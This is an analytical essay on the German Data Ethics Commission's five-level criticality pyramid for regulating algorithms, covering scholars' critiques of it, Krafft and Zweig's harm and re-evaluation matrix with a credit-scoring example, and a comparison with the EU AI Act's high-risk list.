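Thiel thought 32 of these documents, such as pledges and oaths, should come with some way of enforcing them. She excluded demands from groups that can't make companies comply, such as human rights groups, and principles that companies had published without committing themselves to anything. Only three of the 32 clearly had an enforcement mechanism. Another four mentioned some kind of oversight but left its authority unclear, and she found nothing for the remaining 25.

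Thiel suspected that companies were producing empty words because profits still came far ahead of ethics. Her main example was Apple, which belongs to the Partnership on AI, an industry group whose members promise to work to protect privacy. Apple employees nevertheless listened to what users said to its voice assistant Siri, and according to Thiel, the company stopped only when it faced a class action.

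The survey shows that in 2019 a company could easily publish an ethical commitment without telling the public who would check it. It shows less about how companies behaved, since they may have had internal controls they didn't publish. Apple's case is worrying, but one scandal can't show how common such behaviour is. Thiel could not establish whether another 12 documents, mostly from companies and industry associations, were binding. Her figures were preliminary, and someone else might have chosen a different 32 documents.

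By 2020 the inventory had grown to more than 160 guidelines, and Haas and Gießler's *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020), written for AlgorithmWatch, found that only a fraction had the necessary enforcement mechanisms. *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*, a summary by CEPIS, a federation of European informatics societies, reports that ten had concrete proposals for enforcement. That is about 6%, roughly the same share as Thiel's seven out of 109.

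Most of the commitments Thiel examined apparently existed only on paper, which is a problem for Bitkom's three-tier sketch because it relied heavily on codes of conduct. But companies had written these commitments when little depended on them, and they might write better ones if an authority had to approve the code. For software that strongly affects people's lives, Thiel preferred a strict procedure like the one for medical devices, which is closer to the commission's idea of licences.

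The survey barely covers eco's existing complaints office, which deals with content that the law already defines as illegal. A similar office for unfair algorithms would first need someone to write a standard of fairness for it to apply.

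## Scholars on whether five levels can be applied

Most scholars who commented on the pyramid agreed that rules for software should get stricter as the possible harm grows, but they were less sure that anyone could assign a particular system to one of the five levels. Bitkom and AlgorithmWatch had much the same worry about the borders between levels. The scholars also asked who would classify the systems and what that person would examine.

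### Five comments from October 2019

When the report came out, the Science Media Center, a German press office that gathers experts' comments for journalists, published statements by five researchers in *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019). Three specialised in law and regulation: Matthias Kettemann, who studied rules for online communication at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg; Tobias Keber, a professor of media law in Stuttgart; and Anne Riechert, a professor of data protection law in Frankfurt. The other two were Christian Grimme, who worked on information systems in Münster, and Tobias Matzner, professor of media, algorithms and society in Paderborn. The statements are first reactions, and Grimme said he had not had time to reach a final judgement.

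Riechert was the most positive about the pyramid. She called criticality a sensible and detailed concept for practical use and liked that it did not treat every system the same. But she noted that lawmakers still had to define the test for potential harm, so part of what she praised did not exist yet. Keber noticed the same gap but minded it less. He described the pyramid as a general model that media law researchers and the legislatures of the German states now had to work out in detail, and he thought the report gave them useful guidance.

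Kettemann thought the report was very good and the graduated oversight innovative and important. However, he warned that general rules for all sectors are enormously complex to write, so EUVAS might remain very abstract. He also regretted that the commission had concentrated on law and given less weight to what computer scientists know about the variety of algorithms and the impossibility of predicting their use. This unpredictability is a serious problem for the pyramid, because a system's level depends on its use, and a developer who cannot predict the use cannot determine the level.

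Kettemann also objected to the commission's recommendation that users of every social network should be able to get lawful posts restored, even if the posts broke the network's own rules. He pointed out that a network for cat lovers would then have to accept pictures of dogs, and he wanted to limit the rule to open networks of considerable importance. The commission had not graduated this recommendation at all. Its own risk-based approach would have helped here, since a small specialist forum does little harm by deleting off-topic posts.

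Grimme found some of the recommendations very cautious and *schwammig* (woolly). He accepted that one can judge a system by its context and the severity of possible harm, but he had many questions about how this would work. He asked who sets the levels and whether the process is democratic. He also asked who assesses a very complex system and, if its behaviour depends on the data it has learned from, whether the inspector should examine the algorithm or the data.

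The commission had answered the last of these questions in recommendation 36, where it told assessors to look at both. It had only partly answered the first, since it left open who would apply the test. The law professor Mario Martini, a member of the commission, had already considered how lawmakers might handle this in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), a study that vzbv commissioned before the report came out. He rejected a "one size fits all" solution because the uses of algorithms are too varied. He discussed possible thresholds, such as the number of people affected and whether they have alternatives, and the constitutional limits on letting private bodies, including expert commissions, fill in the details of the law.

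Grimme's comments on social bots, which are automated accounts on social media, suggest that rules can be hard to enforce even after a system has been sorted into a level. An operator who uses bots to manipulate people has no reason to label them as the commission wanted, and can easily work from outside Europe. If the platform had to label the bots instead, it would first have to detect them, and could then delete the dangerous ones. Only detectable, harmless bots would be left to label, and Grimme saw little use in labelling those. He also asked how much automation makes a person's account a bot. His argument is strong for deliberate manipulation, but it does not apply to a company's customer service chatbot, whose operator is easy to find and would probably obey the law.

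Matzner addressed the number of levels most directly. He thought an assessment had to consider the data, the algorithm, the context, the people affected and the kind of user, such as a company, a public authority or a political party. He was not sure that five simple levels could cover all these factors, and expected that regulators would need more elaborate tools. As evidence he pointed to the report's special requirements for courts and for platforms that select news and opinions, which the commission would not have needed if the level alone determined the duties.

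### The model behind the pyramid

The commission adapted its levels from a scheme by the computer scientists Krafft and Zweig, which vzbv published in January 2019. Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, deal with systems that judge people, mainly those that learn their rules from data. They do not start with a single scale. They place each system in a matrix with two dimensions:

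- **Potential for harm** is the sum of the harm that wrong decisions do to individuals, plus any harm to society that goes beyond this sum.
- **Re-evaluation** is how easily someone can get a second judgement after a wrong one, either by switching to a provider with a different system or by appealing to a human.

The risk grows with the harm and shrinks as re-evaluation gets easier. The position in the matrix determines which of five classes applies, and each of classes 1 to 3 adds duties to those of the classes below it.

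| Class | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None permanently; tests afterwards if someone suspects harm | Personalised advertising for clothes |
| 1 | Name the learning method and quality measure, explain the system's role in the decision, let outsiders test it with inputs of their own | Google's search engine, while it personalises little |
| 2 | Disclose what data the system uses, let supervisors recalculate its quality | Personalised job advertisements |
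| 3 | Give supervisors the training data and insight into the learning process, use only explainable methods | Choosing which voters see which election advertisements |
| 4 | No learning systems, unless a sufficient overall benefit is provable | China's planned citizen score, which the authors put in the highest-risk corner |

Krafft and Zweig offer a rule of thumb that a system belongs at least in class 1 if it takes part in a social decision process subject to legal requirements. The commission's summary has no comparable rule for the border between its levels 1 and 2. Krafft and Zweig also recommend assuming the worst case where information is missing, which gives operators a reason to disclose more than they have to.

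But their most urgent recommendation was to test whether the matrix is useful, even though five classes had "so far" proved stable in their discussions with experts. They admitted that people with different viewpoints may put the same system in different parts of the matrix. The Chinese government, for example, would see great benefits in its citizen score and rate the harm much lower. They therefore proposed workshops in which companies, consumer advocates, politicians and lawyers would place real systems together until they largely agreed. Participants would also place human decision-making in the matrix, which would have provided the comparison that Bitkom wanted.

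### One credit scorer or ten

The paper discusses credit scoring without assigning it to a class, which makes credit scoring a good test case. Suppose a woman who has always repaid her debts wants to build a house, but a scoring company wrongly rates her as a bad risk. Krafft and Zweig call the harm to the individual existentially high. Wrong scores also harm society, because people miss economic opportunities if scores are too low, and banks eventually stop lending if scores are too high.

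First, assume that one company supplies the scores for nearly every bank. She can apply to a second and a third bank, but they all see the same score. The system is high on potential for harm and offers almost no re-evaluation, so it moves towards the dangerous corner of the matrix. Now assume that ten companies compete, with different models, and that each bank chooses its own. A wrong score is still a serious matter, but she may get the loan from the second bank. The potential for harm has hardly changed, while the second dimension has changed a great deal, and the system may belong in a lower class. (This only works if the ten companies do not share their mistakes. If they all buy data from a source that has confused her with a debtor of the same name, she will have ten bad scores.)

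The commission's pyramid gives a similar result. The dominant scorer is on level 4, and a company with nine competitors would presumably be lower, because market power and reversibility count towards criticality.

A supervisor who only knows that a system is on level 4 cannot tell whether its mistakes are unusually harmful or whether people cannot avoid them, and these problems need different remedies. Krafft and Zweig mention automated tax assessment, where the state has a monopoly but a taxpayer can object and have a human official look at the case again. A right to such a review would move the dominant credit scorer to a safer place in the matrix, even if the scoring model stayed the same. It would do little about personalised advertising for untested medical treatments, which Krafft and Zweig consider very harmful to vulnerable people. Even if many companies compete to sell such treatments,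 a patient who has already taken one cannot undo it by changing provider.

This loss is smaller than it may seem when a matrix is replaced by a pyramid. Krafft and Zweig also assign each system to a single class, and the duties depend only on that class. Their two dimensions are not completely separate, because they write elsewhere that having a choice of systems reduces the potential for harm itself. Neither scheme has numerical thresholds. If the ten scorers merge into five and then into three, readers cannot tell from either text when the remaining companies would move to a higher level.

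The two schemes differ more over what a dominant scorer should disclose. On level 4, the commission considered making operators publish the factors in a score and their weights. Krafft and Zweig warn that people try to manipulate a score when something they want depends on it, and that learning the rules is most worthwhile when there are few systems on the market. The commission's rule would therefore require the most publicity where applicants have the strongest reason to game the score. In class 3, Krafft and Zweig let experts or supervisors see this information, which reduces the problem but leaves applicants dependent on the judgement of those who see it.

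### Harm that nobody expected

Both schemes assume that someone can estimate the harm in advance. Krafft and Zweig's example of airline seating shows how difficult this can be. In a survey of passengers, 35% of Ryanair customers who had not paid extra for seats sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18%. A study by the Royal Aeronautical Society later found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the escape routes, which can slow everyone down. An assessor who considered only the passengers' disappointment would have missed this risk and put the seating algorithm on the lowest level.

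After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, examined the problem in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*. They call criticality a promising approach that is necessary but not sufficient for making AI trustworthy. Its main weaknesses, in their view, are that it simplifies heavily and that the harm from AI systems is hard to foresee.

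The likelihood of harm is half of the commission's definition of criticality. According to Heesen and colleagues, engineers can calculate this likelihood if they know how a system is built and how often its parts fail, but for new AI systems they often know neither well enough. People also suspect or fear the harms of these systems but have not measured them, especially harms to society such as damage to constitutional principles. Heesen and colleagues therefore suggested rough substitutes: how widely people use the system, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and how well users can stop it before it spreads to other systems. They concluded that sorting AI into concrete levels was possible only to a very limited extent at the time.

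Levels may still work in some cases. The same paper describes ISO 26262, an international safety standard for car electronics with four levels of increasingly strict requirements. That standard covers one kind of product, and engineers have long experience of how cars fail, whereas the commission wanted a single model for everything from drinks machines to weapons. The comparison supports Kettemann's worry about general rules and, to some extent, Bitkom's preference for sectoral ones.

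Heesen and colleagues recommended judging each system case by case in its context instead of proposing a better set of levels. Their assessment has two dimensions, much like Krafft and Zweig's. One is the possible harm to life and other important legal interests. The other is people's freedom of action, including whether they can opt out, reverse a decision or choose another provider. A company that combines two systems would have to assess the combination as a new system. Assessing each case is more accurate than assigning a fixed level, but it takes more work, and a company would find the result even harder to predict.

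### Is a framework enough?

Hansen explained the report to her fellow computer scientists in FIfF-Kommunikation. Her article comes closest to answering these scholars, although she was not replying to them. She wrote that the report contains neither draft laws nor technical specifications, although some people had expected them. The coalition agreement had asked for a "development framework", which others now had to make concrete. She invited computer scientists to contribute criticism and proposals for putting the recommendations into practice.

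Grimme and Matzner doubted whether anyone could turn the scheme into a working test at all, and calling it a framework does not settle that. They were not asking for a draft law. Calling it a framework is a fair answer to anyone who wanted finished rules, since a commission with only a year cannot write a technical standard for all software, although the Data Ethics Commission's mandate did include specific recommendations.

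Hansen's account of the commission's discussions gives some support to the doubters. She writes that people debating ethical principles agree very quickly on abstract statements but find they need discussion once they look at details. The members found it helpful to work through concrete scenarios. If they had also published a dozen scenarios, with a level and reasons for each, readers could have checked whether the sorting worked. Kelber relayed about one example per level, and one of them, dynamic pricing, is a difficult case.

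### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The EU avoided much of this difficulty by listing high-risk purposes. The AI Act bans certain practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems and requires transparency for some others, such as chatbots. It places few or no specific duties on most other systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that already need an independent check, or if its purpose is on the list, which covers areas such as education, employment and policing.

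Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list, except where the purpose is to detect fraud. The dominant scorer and its ten imaginary competitors would therefore all be in the same class, and none of them would have to estimate its market power. Factors like those in the Data Ethics Commission's report still matter, including the number of people affected and whether they can reverse the outcome, but the European Commission, not individual companies, has to weigh them when it adds uses to the list. This is much easier to apply than the pyramid. However, a use that causes unexpected harm isn't covered until someone adds it to the list, and seat allocation on planes is not on it.

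Applying the list still requires some judgement. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception, which should exclude most credit scorers, but other companies have to decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. The European Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples. Large language models were another problem, and they supported Kettemann's point about unpredictable uses, because the same model can write poems, code and credit reports and so has no single purpose to look up in the list. Lawmakers added separate rules for such general-purpose models, with further duties for the most capable ones.

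There is some evidence that the German report influenced the Act. The European Commission's White Paper mentioned the five-level scheme by name. It proposed two classes, while the draft Act had four, which fits Wendehorst's view that the pyramid guided EU lawmakers. But this does not show how much the report mattered, because risk levels were already common in technical standards, and Heesen and colleagues describe several similar schemes for AI.

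In late 2026 there was still little experience with the Act's high-risk rules. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August of that year, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A main reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Without them, a credit-scoring company could look up its risk class in the Act's list and still not know exactly how to test its model. The Data Ethics Commission had asked for such testing standards in recommendation 57.
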